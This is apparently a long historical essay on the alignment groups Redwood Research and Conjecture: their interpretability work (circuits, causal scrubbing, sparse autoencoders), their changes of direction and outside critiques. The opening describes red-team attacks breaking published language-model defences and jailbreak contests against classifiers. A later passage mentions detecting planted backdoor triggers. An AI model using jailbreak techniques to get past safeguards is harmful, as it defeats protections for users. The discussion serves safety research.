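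Later results suggest that Redwood's original aim was too high, though its design was sound. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one, and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Anthropic has had more success with classifiers that filter what a model writes, as Redwood's did. In early 2025 it reported that testers had spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version without finding one technique that got the model to answer most of a list of forbidden questions. In a public contest that February, one participant found such a technique against a later version. A cheaper version followed in January 2026, and testers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours. These times are much longer than Redwood's 26 minutes. But Anthropic's tests were also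 easier to pass, because an isolated bad answer did not count as a defeat, whereas Redwood had wanted a system that never produced one.

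## Redwood Research's interpretability work and its change of direction

During 2022 Redwood moved much of its effort from adversarial training to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal computations that produce it. The injury classifier project had shown that researchers can conclude little from a test in which a model behaves well. If they understood why a model gave its answers, they might be able to predict its behaviour on inputs unlike any they had tried.

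In a podcast on Redwood Research's blog, Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt recall that they were optimistic at the time and thought ARC's theorists might find a good solution to alignment within months. Greenblatt had come to Redwood to write and teach material for one of its courses, and he worked on theory before joining the interpretability projects.

### How a small model picks the right name

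Redwood's best-known interpretability result came from searching for a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Shlegeris says he mainly contributed by urging the researchers to find "the biggest circuit ever". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names so far, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one left.

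Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next word, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong one's on average. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

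GPT-2 small keeps a list of numbers for each word and updates these lists in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones. A head gives each earlier word a weight and copies most from the words with the largest weights. Researchers say that the head "attends to" those words. The circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

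| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous token heads | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that record to find "went", which also reveals where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition heads | At the final "to", use this information to steer the name mover heads away from "John" |
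| Name mover heads | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over if the name mover heads stop working |

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output with what it had produced on a sentence with three unrelated names. They sent the replacement only along a chosen route, such as directly to the final scores, and measured how much the lead of "Mary" in those scores shrank. This method, path patching, identified three name mover heads. They then looked for the heads that influenced those three, and so on back to the start.

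Redwood's researchers also checked whether the attention heads did what their names suggest. When they simulated a name mover head attending to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The S-inhibition heads passed on both which name to avoid and where it first appeared, and the position mattered more.

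The backup heads surprised the researchers. When they disabled all three name mover heads, the lead fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 paper, describes similar self-repair in larger language models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* adds that it happens on ordinary text when researchers disable a single head, though the repair is noisy and incomplete. Self-repair complicates a common interpretability experiment, because a part may be important even if the model still works after researchers disable it.

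### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for an explanation of this kind. They ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three different names. This removed information about which name was repeated but kept the grammar of the sentence.

Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. If F is the average lead of the right name, M the model and C the circuit, the gap was

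|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46.

The circuit therefore achieved 87 percent of the model's lead of 3.56.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate circuits that each find the right name, and needs only one of them. Either one alone would look faithful. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model and checks that they still behave alike:

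|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K.

The researchers could not test every possible set because there were too many. The gap was small when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one at a time, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original lead. The circuit and the model could therefore behave very differently when the same heads were removed. The worst sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain them.

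A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. To test this, the researchers looked, for each head, for a situation in which removing it changed the result. Every head made a difference of at least 1 percent of the original lead, though some contributed very little.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1 on the faithfulness test, smaller than the full circuit's. It did worse than the full circuit on the easier completeness tests and about as badly on the hardest one. A small gap on the faithfulness test is therefore poor evidence that researchers have found every component the model uses for the task.

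The explanation helped the researchers predict a mistake. Since the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

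The researchers also left much of the model unexplained. Between its attention layers, GPT-2 small has layers that process each word separately. The model could not do the task when the researchers disabled all but the first of these layers, but they did not study what the layers contributed. They had also picked a task with a simple rule behind it, so their success did not show that most of what a language model does is equally easy to explain.

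### Causal scrubbing

Each interpretability team had tested its explanations in its own way, and readers had to judge how convincing the tests were. In December 2022 Redwood published *Causal Scrubbing*, which describes a general method for testing explanations. Researchers turn an explanation into a precise hypothesis, then replace every activation that, according to the hypothesis, could change without affecting the result. The method drew heavily on ARC's work on heuristic arguments.

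Suppose a network reads three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two answers, and that part C and the third number are irrelevant. To test this hypothesis on the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure starts at the output and works back towards the input.

At each step, it replaces the activation of a relevant part with one from a randomly chosen input for which, according to the hypothesis, that part gives the same answer. For A, it could use the input (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. For an irrelevant part such as C, it can use any input. It does the same for whatever feeds into each relevant part, so a single run can combine activations from many inputs. These swaps don't make the network less accurate if A checks only whether the first number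 is greater than 3, but the network will make more mistakes if A also depends on the third number.

Redwood used activations from other inputs because the usual alternatives, setting an activation to zero or to its average, can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The network might then fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Activations from other inputs are ones the network actually produces, but they carry no information about the current input beyond what the hypothesis allows.

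The researchers scored a hypothesis by the share of the network's performance that survived. They compared the network's loss after scrubbing with its normal loss and with a random baseline, which they obtained by shuffling the correct answers among the inputs:

loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − normal loss).

If the random loss is 2.0, the normal loss 1.0 and the scrubbed loss 1.2, the hypothesis recovers (2.0 − 1.2) / (2.0 − 1.0) = 80 percent of the gap between random and normal loss.

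One published application concerned induction heads in a two-layer language model. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, these heads help the model predict B when A appears again. According to *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a simple hypothesis close to the standard account recovered only 35 percent of the loss, missing most of the heads' effect. A somewhat more general hypothesis recovered 89 percent.

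A high score can also mislead. A hypothesis that every part of a network matters allows no replacements, so it scores perfectly without explaining anything. The procedure misses some wrong hypotheses because it checks whether a part treats inputs as equivalent in the way the hypothesis claims, which is a weaker test than checking what the part computes.

The percentage is also hard to interpret on its own. Redwood tested its explanation of a small network that judged whether brackets were correctly paired, and one detailed version recovered 72 percent of the loss. But the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, higher than the 0.57 a program would get by ignoring the brackets and always giving the same probability. The network was very confident in its answers, so the random baseline was extremely bad and left plenty of room to improve on it. For that reason, Redwood still considered the explanation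 meaningful.

Causal scrubbing did not become the common standard. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, found that most interpretability studies still used ad hoc evaluations. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to circuits that other researchers had published. Removing 20 percent of the connections from two of these circuits made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

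### Choosing between "is" and "was"

Greenblatt tried a harder task, in work that remains mostly unpublished. He wanted to know how very small language models, with two to four layers, predict whether "is" or "was" is more likely to come next. The choice comes up constantly in ordinary text and accounts for a fairly large part of a model's loss, and almost anything in a passage might be relevant to it.

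He rewrote the models so that he could split each prediction into a sum. A positive total favours "was":

score = Σ a(wᵢ) + Σ b(wᵢ, wⱼ) + Σ c(wᵢ, wⱼ, wₖ) + …

The first sum contains the effect of each word by itself, the second the extra effect of each pair, and the third the extra effect of each group of three. Take the words "Yesterday she said the sky", with invented numbers. "Yesterday" might add 2.0, and "sky" might subtract 0.1. "Yesterday" and "said" together might subtract another 0.6, because what someone said yesterday could still be true. These terms add up to 1.3, which favors "was".

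Greenblatt read a huge amount of web text to work out what the terms represented, and found many small rules. Some depended on whether a word was capitalized, and others partly cancelled the effect of simpler rules. The number of possible terms also grows quickly, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs and 125 trillion ordered triples. He and his colleagues spent much of their time writing software to make the calculations practical, and he made the most progress on models they had designed to be easier to split into such terms.

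Greenblatt could explain some of the rules but couldn't turn them into a short, complete account of how the models chose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ten strongest rules account for 40 percent of a model's performance and the next thousand add 0.05 percent each. An explanation short enough to read would leave out more than half of the performance, and one that covered 90 percent would need 1,010 rules. The rules also overlap, so a person can't study each one separately and add up the results. He saw no obvious way to reproduce the models' choices except by training another model.

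He concluded that researchers often find one real mechanism and mistake it for the whole explanation. An experiment may correctly show that changing one part of the model changes the answer, but that part might account for only a small share of the behaviour. The same concern applies to the indirect-object study, though Wang and colleagues at least measured how much their circuit left out.

The "is" and "was" work is limited evidence about language models in general. Greenblatt studied only very small models, and he thinks larger ones are easier to understand in some ways but not in most. He suspects he was splitting the models up in the wrong way. Because he did not publish most of the work, nobody outside Redwood can check whether a better method would have found a simpler pattern.

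### The reassessment of late 2022

By late 2022 Redwood had applied causal scrubbing to various explanations people had proposed. Shlegeris recalls that the scores were "pretty unimpressive", including for some explanations that he and his colleagues had thought were good. Greenblatt felt the literature had led the team to believe that researchers understood these models better than they did, though he acknowledges that the team may have read the papers carelessly.

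Around December, Shlegeris reconsidered whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. During a week-long break in a training programme Redwood was running on the subject, he thought about what it would mean to understand a model and became much more pessimistic.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt also asked which safety problems could be solved only by understanding a model's internal workings. For most of the problems they considered, they found an easier method that did not require explaining those workings in detail. Shlegeris came to doubt that networks have parts that people can usefully study separately. Biologists can treat a protein as a unit because its pieces are attached to one another and interact much more with each other than with anything else. He thinks a neural network probably has no comparable units above the basic mathematical operations.

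Redwood spent the first half of 2023 looking for problems where access to a model's internals would give researchers a clear advantage. In one project, the team tried to detect, while a model was running, whether someone had planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in it. They began with elaborate methods, partly inspired by causal scrubbing, and eventually found that simple ones worked better. Shlegeris now thinks the search was a step in the right direction but led the team to study settings that were too strange and abstract. Redwood then turned to safeguards for models that may be misaligned.

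### Courses, departures and the critique of 2023

Redwood also trained newcomers. Its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) taught practical engineering skills, mostly to people early in their careers. The Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX) temporarily brought about 30 to 50 junior people to Berkeley to work on interpretability projects. REMIX was under way when Shlegeris lost confidence in interpretability research.

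The anonymous critics who had called the injury classifier's failure unsurprising also questioned REMIX. They had heard that many projects lacked good supervision, and they saw little reason to train so many people in research that Redwood expected to leave within six months. But a member of ARC Evals wrote that Redwood's programmes were ARC Evals' largest single source of staff and had supplied three employees and two people working on a trial basis.

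Redwood's research staff peaked at 15, or 20 with interns, and had fallen to 10 by March 2023. The critics counted about ten departures, including some layoffs, and noted that two researchers who co-wrote the causal scrubbing work had left. They blamed a lack of senior machine learning researchers for two disruptive changes of agenda, each of which led to several people losing their jobs. They also said that Redwood had dismissed some people with little warning, and a commenter who said they were a former employee reported a similar experience.

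In a public reply, Thomas said Redwood's most important mistake was growing too quickly. Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him about it several times. He had worried that waiting for a clearer research plan before growing would slow down learning and keep people out of the field, but now thought he had been wrong. He regretted that the growth had given some staff an unexpectedly bad experience, and expected a smaller team to be better managed.

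Others disputed the complaint about seniority. Steinhardt rated Shlegeris equal to a research scientist at a leading university, weaker in experimental work but very strong conceptually, which led some of the critics to think better of him. Another commenter pointed out that the whole field was short of senior researchers, so telling Redwood to hire them was not much help. Filan replied that the criticism could still be useful to people deciding whether to fund Redwood or work there. Someone else argued that conventional experience matters less in interpretability, where it can even teach bad habits.

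The critics also thought Redwood had published too little. Conferences had accepted only two of its papers, the one on the injury classifier and *Interpretability in the Wild*. The critics admired the second paper but did not think it better than work by independent researchers and doctoral students, such as the probe that Burns and colleagues had trained without labels. Causal scrubbing had appeared mainly as a series of posts on a forum that few researchers outside the alignment community read.

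Thomas agreed that Redwood was producing too little research but considered causal scrubbing much more important than the indirect-object study. One commenter thought Redwood published a normal amount for the work it had done, and that publishing more would lower the quality. That is a fair reason to hold back weak results, but it does not apply to the "is" and "was" work. Shlegeris himself thinks much of that work was interesting, and other researchers could have learned from an honest account of why it failed.

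### Later judgements

Shlegeris now says Redwood should have chosen to "not do interpretability, basically". He wishes the team had thought harder about how quickly AI might advance and what a company's safety plan should be, which he believes would have led it to its later work sooner. If it was going to study interpretability, he thinks it should have acted like biologists with the first microscope, using simple methods to check simple questions and reporting whatever it saw. Greenblatt agrees that avoiding the subject would have been reasonable. Shlegeris still credits the indirect-object study with helping the field, at least by showing that explanations would not always be as neat as people hoped.

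Neither man thinks all interpretability research is useless. Greenblatt points to exercises at Anthropic in which researchers look for a problem that colleagues planted in a model. In the cases so far, noticing that a single relevant feature was active was enough to find it, without a detailed account of how the model worked. He doubts that mechanistic interpretability will solve most safety problems in time, and worries that Anthropic relies on it too much.

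Many specialists have also lowered their ambitions. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to using whatever methods made progress on specific safety problems. Others still pursue the older goal by different means. In November 2025 researchers at OpenAI reported finding small, understandable circuits for simple tasks in models trained with most connections set to zero. Such models cost far more to train and run than ordinary ones of similar ability. ARC also still hopes for complete explanations.

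Researchers still use the indirect-object task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes an attempt to predict GPT-2 small's mistakes on it. The study uses this task because the answers are easy to score and the findings can be compared with earlier work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's description of the circuit, which gets the main groups of heads right but credits the discovery to Anthropic. If a model can already recall the published answer, researchers cannot easily use the task to test whether it could discover a circuit by itself.

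## Conjecture, a venture-funded alignment company

Conjecture's founders thought it closest in spirit to Redwood, but they planned to rely on investors and later on product revenue, while donors had paid for Redwood's changes of direction. Conjecture also began with interpretability and gave it up within about a year. It then staked the company on a design for AI systems whose details it mostly kept secret.

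### From EleutherAI to a company

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as an online collective of volunteers. OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 but did not release the model, and the volunteers wanted to build a copy that anyone could download. They released the Pile, a large collection of training text, in December 2020, followed by increasingly large models: GPT-Neo in March 2021, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters that June, and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion in February 2022. All were much smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, but they were among the largest open models of their time. Redwood built its story generator on GPT-Neo.

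Leahy defended these releases on safety grounds. He thought the danger came from people knowing that large language models were possible, which GPT-3 had already shown. He also thought access to the models would help alignment researchers more than it would speed up AI.

Connor Leahy and Sid Black were frustrated with running EleutherAI, a loose collective, and wanted a proper organization. They founded Conjecture with Gabriel Alfour, who had run Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that worked on the software behind the cryptocurrency Tezos. Conjecture's *Our Story* dates the company to March 2022, but it already had four employees in late 2021. EleutherAI remained separate and kept publishing models.

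### The case for investors

Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mainly from commercial investors. Its backers included Nat Friedman, former head of the software site GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison of the payments company Stripe; Tezos co-creator Arthur Breitman; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX.

Leahy explained the choice of venture funding in Adam Shimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), a public question session held the day after the announcement. The founders had wanted at least $10 million at once, and charitable funders seldom gave that much to an unproven team with unusual ideas. Charitable funders also set more conditions than the venture capitalists did, which had surprised some of the founders. Leahy said he wanted to be able, within five years, to turn a billion dollars into many teams of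 three to ten people, each testing a different approach to alignment. He added that the company would change its strategy if philanthropists offered $200 million a year for alignment work.

The researcher Ethan Perez doubted that products would help, because they take a lot of work to build and profitable ones can make other companies race harder. Leahy replied that separate teams would build online services on top of Conjecture's models, so alignment researchers would lose little time. He also thought existing models were capable enough for a company to make large profits without improving on them. If so, Conjecture would not have to build stronger models as long as customers were content with weaker ones, but a profitable product could still draw more money into AI. In a footnote to its announcement, Conjecture promised to ask many researchers about the risks of a product before releasing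 it.

Other participants asked what would hold the company to its purpose. Its website called it an "artificial general intelligence company", a term for one working on AI that can do most of what people can. Leahy called the wording overzealous and said he would change it. He knew of no reliable way to prove to competitors that Conjecture was not racing them, and no mechanism that could bind him to humanity's interests. As assurance, he pointed to his past conduct and pledged to stay in control of the company. The founders' control protected Conjecture from its investors, but it also gave outsiders a reason to worry, because keeping the company to its purpose depended entirely on the founders.

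### Language models as simulators

Conjecture's best-known conceptual work was *Simulators*, which two people published in September 2022 under the shared pseudonym janus. *Simulators* argues that a model trained only to predict text resembles the laws of physics, which determine how objects move but have no goals. Alignment researchers had often imagined an advanced AI as an agent that pursues a goal, and janus argued that this picture is wrong for such a model. The characters and processes that appear in the model's text, which janus called simulacra, may have goals, and a single model can produce characters with opposite goals.

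A simple formula captures part of the idea. Let s stand for a kind of writer who might have produced the prompt. The model's prediction is then a weighted average over possible writers:

p(next word | prompt) = Σ p(s | prompt) × p(next word | prompt, s).

In an invented example, a prompt ends with "The capital of Australia is", which a careful writer would complete with "Canberra" 98 percent of the time and a careless one 50 percent. If the prompt makes it 70 percent likely that the writer is careful, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 84 percent. If the prompt already contains several mistakes, and the writer is only 20 percent likely to be careful, the probability falls to about 60 percent. The model has lost no knowledge, but it is now mostly imitating a careless writer. OpenAI's code-writing model similarly continued poor code with more poor code.

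On this view, researchers should ask which characters a prompt or a round of training will bring out of a language model, and asking what the model wants may be a mistake. Leahy drew a pessimistic lesson about RLHF, which he compared to giving something alien a smiling mask that stays on only until somebody finds an unexpected prompt.

Janus supported the account mainly with argument and experience of using GPT-3, and proposed no experiment that could have disproved it. Janus also made bold claims about much stronger models, including that a model playing a superintelligent character might in effect be superintelligent. None of the evidence supported this, since a model can imitate the manner of a great chess player without being able to find the same moves. The account also fits a purely predictive model better than one later trained heavily to complete tasks, because that training rewards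 results whether or not any writer would have produced the text.

Still, the vocabulary spread. In *Role play with large language models*, published in Nature in 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues used it to explain a chatbot's claim to have thought of an object in a game of twenty questions. If the user asks for the final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. The model was playing the part of someone who had chosen an object, without having chosen one itself.

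### Polytopes

Conjecture's interpretability team began with the old problem that many neurons, the basic units of a network, respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers would like each neuron to stand for one thing. A common remedy is to look for directions, which are particular combinations of neurons that are active together. In September 2022, Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed another remedy in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*.

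Many networks use neurons that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. This operation is called ReLU. Take a small network with one input x and the output

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(3 − x).

When x is below 1, only the second neuron is on, and the output is 3 − x. Between 1 and 3, both are on, and the output is 2. Above 3, only the first is on, and the output is x − 1. The output is a straight line within each region, and its formula changes only at the boundaries. In a network with many inputs, the regions are many-sided shapes called polytopes. Black and colleagues suggested that these regions, which follow exactly from the network's mathematics, might be better units of explanation than neurons or directions.

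Conjecture's researchers tested the idea mostly on an image classifier. When they multiplied all the activations in a layer by the same factor, the direction stayed the same, but later layers could treat the image as something else. A direction therefore has a fixed meaning only within a limited range. They also found more region boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class, as expected if regions reflect meaning.

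These results show a weakness in explanations based on directions alone, but they do not provide a usable replacement. A layer of 50 neurons has up to 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, or about a quadrillion, so researchers would have to group the regions before they could interpret them. Few later researchers took up the approach.

### Sparse autoencoders

Conjecture's most influential research was an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted on 13 December 2022. Anthropic researchers had recently argued that neural networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving features overlapping directions, an arrangement they called superposition.

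A network with two neurons can represent three features by placing them at equal angles, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is present at a time, the network can tell which one it is. If two are present together, their directions add up and each becomes harder to read. This arrangement, called superposition, therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent most of the time. It also explains why single neurons look confusing, since the first neuron in this example responds to all three features.

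To undo the overlap, Sharkey and colleagues trained a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes a list of activations x, describes it as a combination of directions from a learned dictionary, and rebuilds x from that description. Training minimizes

‖x − Σ cᵢdᵢ‖² + α Σ |cᵢ|,

where dᵢ is the i-th direction in the dictionary, cᵢ is how strongly the autoencoder uses it, and α sets the weight of a penalty on the total. The penalty favours descriptions with few parts. In the example, a dictionary that contains the true second direction can describe that feature with a single entry of 1. A dictionary made of the two neurons' own axes, pointing both ways, needs entries of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so the penalty decides in favour of the true features.

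It was unclear whether this would work with hundreds of features. To test it, the researchers made artificial data from 512 known features packed into 256 dimensions, with only a few active in each example. They compared each true feature with the closest direction in the dictionary. With a suitable penalty and a large enough dictionary, the match was nearly perfect. They had not expected such a simple method to recover the features that generated the data.

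A real model has no known list of true features to check against, so the researchers suggested training dictionaries of different sizes and seeing whether the same directions appeared in each. They acknowledged that their results on a small language model were incomplete. They published early so that others could start using the method, which was unusual for a company that kept its work secret by default.

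Neuroscientists had used a similar technique, sparse coding, since the 1990s, and others had tried a version on language models in 2021. But the toy result gave people a reason to trust a method that took little compute. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, reported that sparse autoencoders found features in real language models that were easier to understand than those found by competing methods. Anthropic published similar results weeks later. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.

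In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and it gave the method a lower priority. The toy data was generated on the assumption that activations are sums of sparse features, and nobody has established how far this holds for large models. By 2026 researchers still widely used sparse autoencoders to form hypotheses about what a model represents, but fewer expected them to give a complete account.

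### Secrecy by default

Conjecture published its internal infohazard policy in July 2022. The policy sorted projects into three levels: public projects, which anyone could know about; private projects, which Conjecture shared with chosen groups, such as its own staff; and secret projects, which it shared only with people it had listed by name. An employee might not know that a secret project existed. The company appointed Leahy, its chief executive, as infohazard coordinator, with access to every secret and private project.

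The policy addressed a real problem, because nobody can take back a hazardous finding after publication. Leahy said that keeping research secret by default would make the company think about each release beforehand instead of trying to limit the damage later. He invited other organizations to adopt similar rules. Many approved of the idea, but according to Conjecture none publicly committed to it.

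Secrecy also made the company hard to assess. In Shimi's question session, someone asked whether interpretability tools built for current models would work on more general systems. Leahy said he expected they would, but that his reasons might be hazardous to share and he wanted an internal review first. Another participant later asked what the review had decided and got no reply. Inside the company, only Leahy could see everything, so hardly anyone else could tell him if the strategy as a whole was going wrong. Conjecture's owners could also drop the policy whenever they wished.

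### The Refine incubator

Shimi, a former independent researcher, ran a programme at Conjecture called Refine, which was meant to produce new independent researchers with their own research agendas. He looked for initiative and an interest in neglected kinds of evidence more than for experience in alignment. He thought experience might even hurt if it made people too committed to existing ways of framing the problem. Participants did not have to contribute to Conjecture's products or research.

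Refine ran in 2022. That November, Shimi published a frank account concluding that the programme had not achieved its main aim of producing researchers with substantially new agendas, and he moved on to other work. One cohort is too small to show that such a programme can't succeed, but the result suggests that inexperienced people, given a few months and freedom from established ideas, will not reliably come up with better ones.

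### A retrospective after eight months

That same month, Conjecture published a review of its first eight months. It was dissatisfied with its research and admitted that it had put too much effort into *Simulators*, because experienced researchers with their own intuitions about language models had not found it helpful. It also thought it had "overinvested in legibility and polish". After the long polytope project, the interpretability team had switched to sprints of about two weeks, writing up each preliminary result and moving on if it did not look promising. The sparse autoencoder post came from this period.

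In December, Conjecture also held written discussions with people from other organizations, including one between Alfour and Christiano, to find out exactly where they disagreed about alignment. By then, Conjecture's leaders had begun moving to a new plan.

### Cognitive emulation

Leahy and Alfour presented that plan, cognitive emulation or CoEm, in February 2023. Longterm Wiki, which copies Conjecture's index of research, gives the plan's goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". Conjecture wanted to build systems that reason in human-like steps, so that people could follow the reasoning and know in advance what a system could and could not do. It no longer hoped to give a powerful system the right goals. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, an online explainer, says such a system would be good at chess for the same reasons people are. A person who studied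 its reasoning could understand its moves, which is often impossible with a strong chess program.

Leahy's anniversary post *Conjecture* (2024) gave the fullest technical description a year later. The company would break a task into basic mental operations. It would use fine-tuning, synthetic training data and ordinary software to make a language model perform each operation without error, and then combine the operations into larger tasks. For example, a system that checks invoices might have one component that finds the total on a page, another that finds the matching entry in the accounts, and a plain program that compares the two numbers. An auditor could inspect every intermediate result, and no component would need information about the system's overall purpose.

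This plan depends on near-perfect components. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. When each step is 99 percent reliable, a chain of ten succeeds about 90 percent of the time, but a chain of a hundred succeeds only about 37 percent of the time. Leahy claimed that this problem was solved, and that if a CoEm system could do a task once, it could repeat it any number of times without fault. He gave no measurements, and no independent test of such a system has appeared. The claim would have been remarkable because the components were language models, which nobody knows how to make perfectly reliable on open-ended text.

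A cognitive emulation (CoEm) system might be unsafe even if each of its steps were flawless. People can follow every step of a long plan and still miss where it leads, and a system that reasons like a person could also deceive, as people do. The approach would help most if each component were too simple to plan anything on its own. But many valuable tasks, such as research, may be hard to split into such simple parts, and a competitor could use an ordinary model for those. Leahy conceded that a CoEm system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but argued that businesses cared more about reliability.

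Readers of the original proposal had asked for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind it. By mid-2023 Conjecture had not answered them, and it withheld details under its infohazard policy. The approach resembled process-based supervision, in which developers reward a model for sound steps rather than good results. Ought had pursued a related idea since before 2020. Without the details, outsiders could not tell what Conjecture had added.

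### Verbalize and the departures

Conjecture released its first public product, Verbalize, in early 2023. It turned recorded speech into text and had little to do with alignment or cognitive emulation. OpenAI had already released Whisper, a free transcription model, and several companies sold competing services. About a third of Conjecture's staff seem to have been working on products at the time. By February 2024 the company had its first enterprise customers for cognitive emulation, though Leahy did not name them.

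Conjecture lost much of its research team over the new direction. Janus had already left in late 2022, and many of the interpretability researchers left after the turn to cognitive emulation, including Sharkey, who went on to help found Apollo Research. In 2023 Leahy argued that mechanistic interpretability was more likely to be dangerous than helpful by default. Conjecture had abandoned interpretability and lost the researcher behind its most successful idea shortly before larger laboratories took up that idea.

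### The anonymous critique of 2023

In June 2023, the anonymous critics who had assessed Redwood published a much harsher assessment of Conjecture. They advised most people to work elsewhere and funders to give the company nothing until it improved its governance. They based their criticisms on very different kinds of evidence.

| Charge | Evidence the critics gave |
|---|---|
| The research was weak and overconfident | Conjecture's published posts |
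| The company hired too fast, from 4 people to at least 22 | Staff profiles on LinkedIn |
| It had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety | Its public statements, plus the critics' understanding of who owned it |
| Leahy had exaggerated an early achievement | His own public correction |
| Leahy told investors that products mattered more to the company than they did | One unnamed researcher's memory of what Leahy had said |
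| Conjecture overstated its standing to government officials | Unnamed sources who had asked for confidentiality |
| Staff reacted defensively to criticism | Unnamed people who had tried to give feedback |

The critics said that all of Conjecture's research combined would not meet the standard of an academic workshop paper. They thought the posts mixed speculation with findings and picked favourable examples. They found *Simulators* useful mainly to newcomers. A friend and colleague of Leahy's rejected the attack on Leahy's character but agreed that the work needed more rigour. He pointed out that the central idea of *Simulators* was older than the company and still lacked technical precision after another year of work.

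The critics were right about much of this, but their standard was a poor fit for the sparse autoencoder post. The post was short and preliminary and never appeared at a conference, yet within a year it had helped start one of the busiest lines of research in interpretability. One commenter had argued at the time that people should not judge Conjecture by its typical result, because it was trying many risky ideas in the hope that one would succeed. Another replied that any team can say this, and that funders still need some reason to expect a success from this one. Both points hold up, because the company did produce a success, but its leaders did not recognize it as one and moved on.

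The charge about Leahy's record concerned his announcement in June 2019, when he was an undergraduate, that he had reproduced GPT-2. His 1.5-billion-parameter model was weaker than the smallest version of GPT-2. He later explained that his measuring code was faulty, that he had mixed test data into the training data, and that he had not tested the finished model. The critics took this as a sign of lasting carelessness. He was a student at the time and corrected the mistake himself, so it is weak evidence about how he ran a company several years later.

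His changes of mind about releasing models are more relevant to Conjecture. He planned to publish his GPT-2 copy in 2019, let others persuade him to wait, argued for open models at EleutherAI, and then adopted one of the strictest secrecy policies in the field. The critics doubted that this policy would last under commercial pressure.

They also blamed Leahy for adding to competition in AI. Dan Hendrycks and others had privately warned him that an open collective would be hard to control. Emad Mostaque recruited much of the first team of Stability AI, a London company that builds and releases large models, from EleutherAI's online community. He later said EleutherAI had split into Stability, which worked on capabilities, and Conjecture, which worked on alignment. Another supporter, the computing firm CoreWeave, sold access to EleutherAI's models. EleutherAI's open models did help safety researchers,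 who used GPT-J in well-known work on how models store facts. But EleutherAI published little alignment research of its own while Leahy was there.

The critics worried that Conjecture would repeat this. They said the founders controlled most of the votes and outside investors owned about a third of the company. They had also heard that Conjecture's attempt to raise a large round from investors sympathetic to its mission had mostly failed, which left it more dependent on ordinary venture capital. They suggested a rule that would give voting control to an independent board once the company passed a certain size. They ranked Conjecture's risk of speeding up AI far below that of OpenAI or Anthropic.

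### The reply

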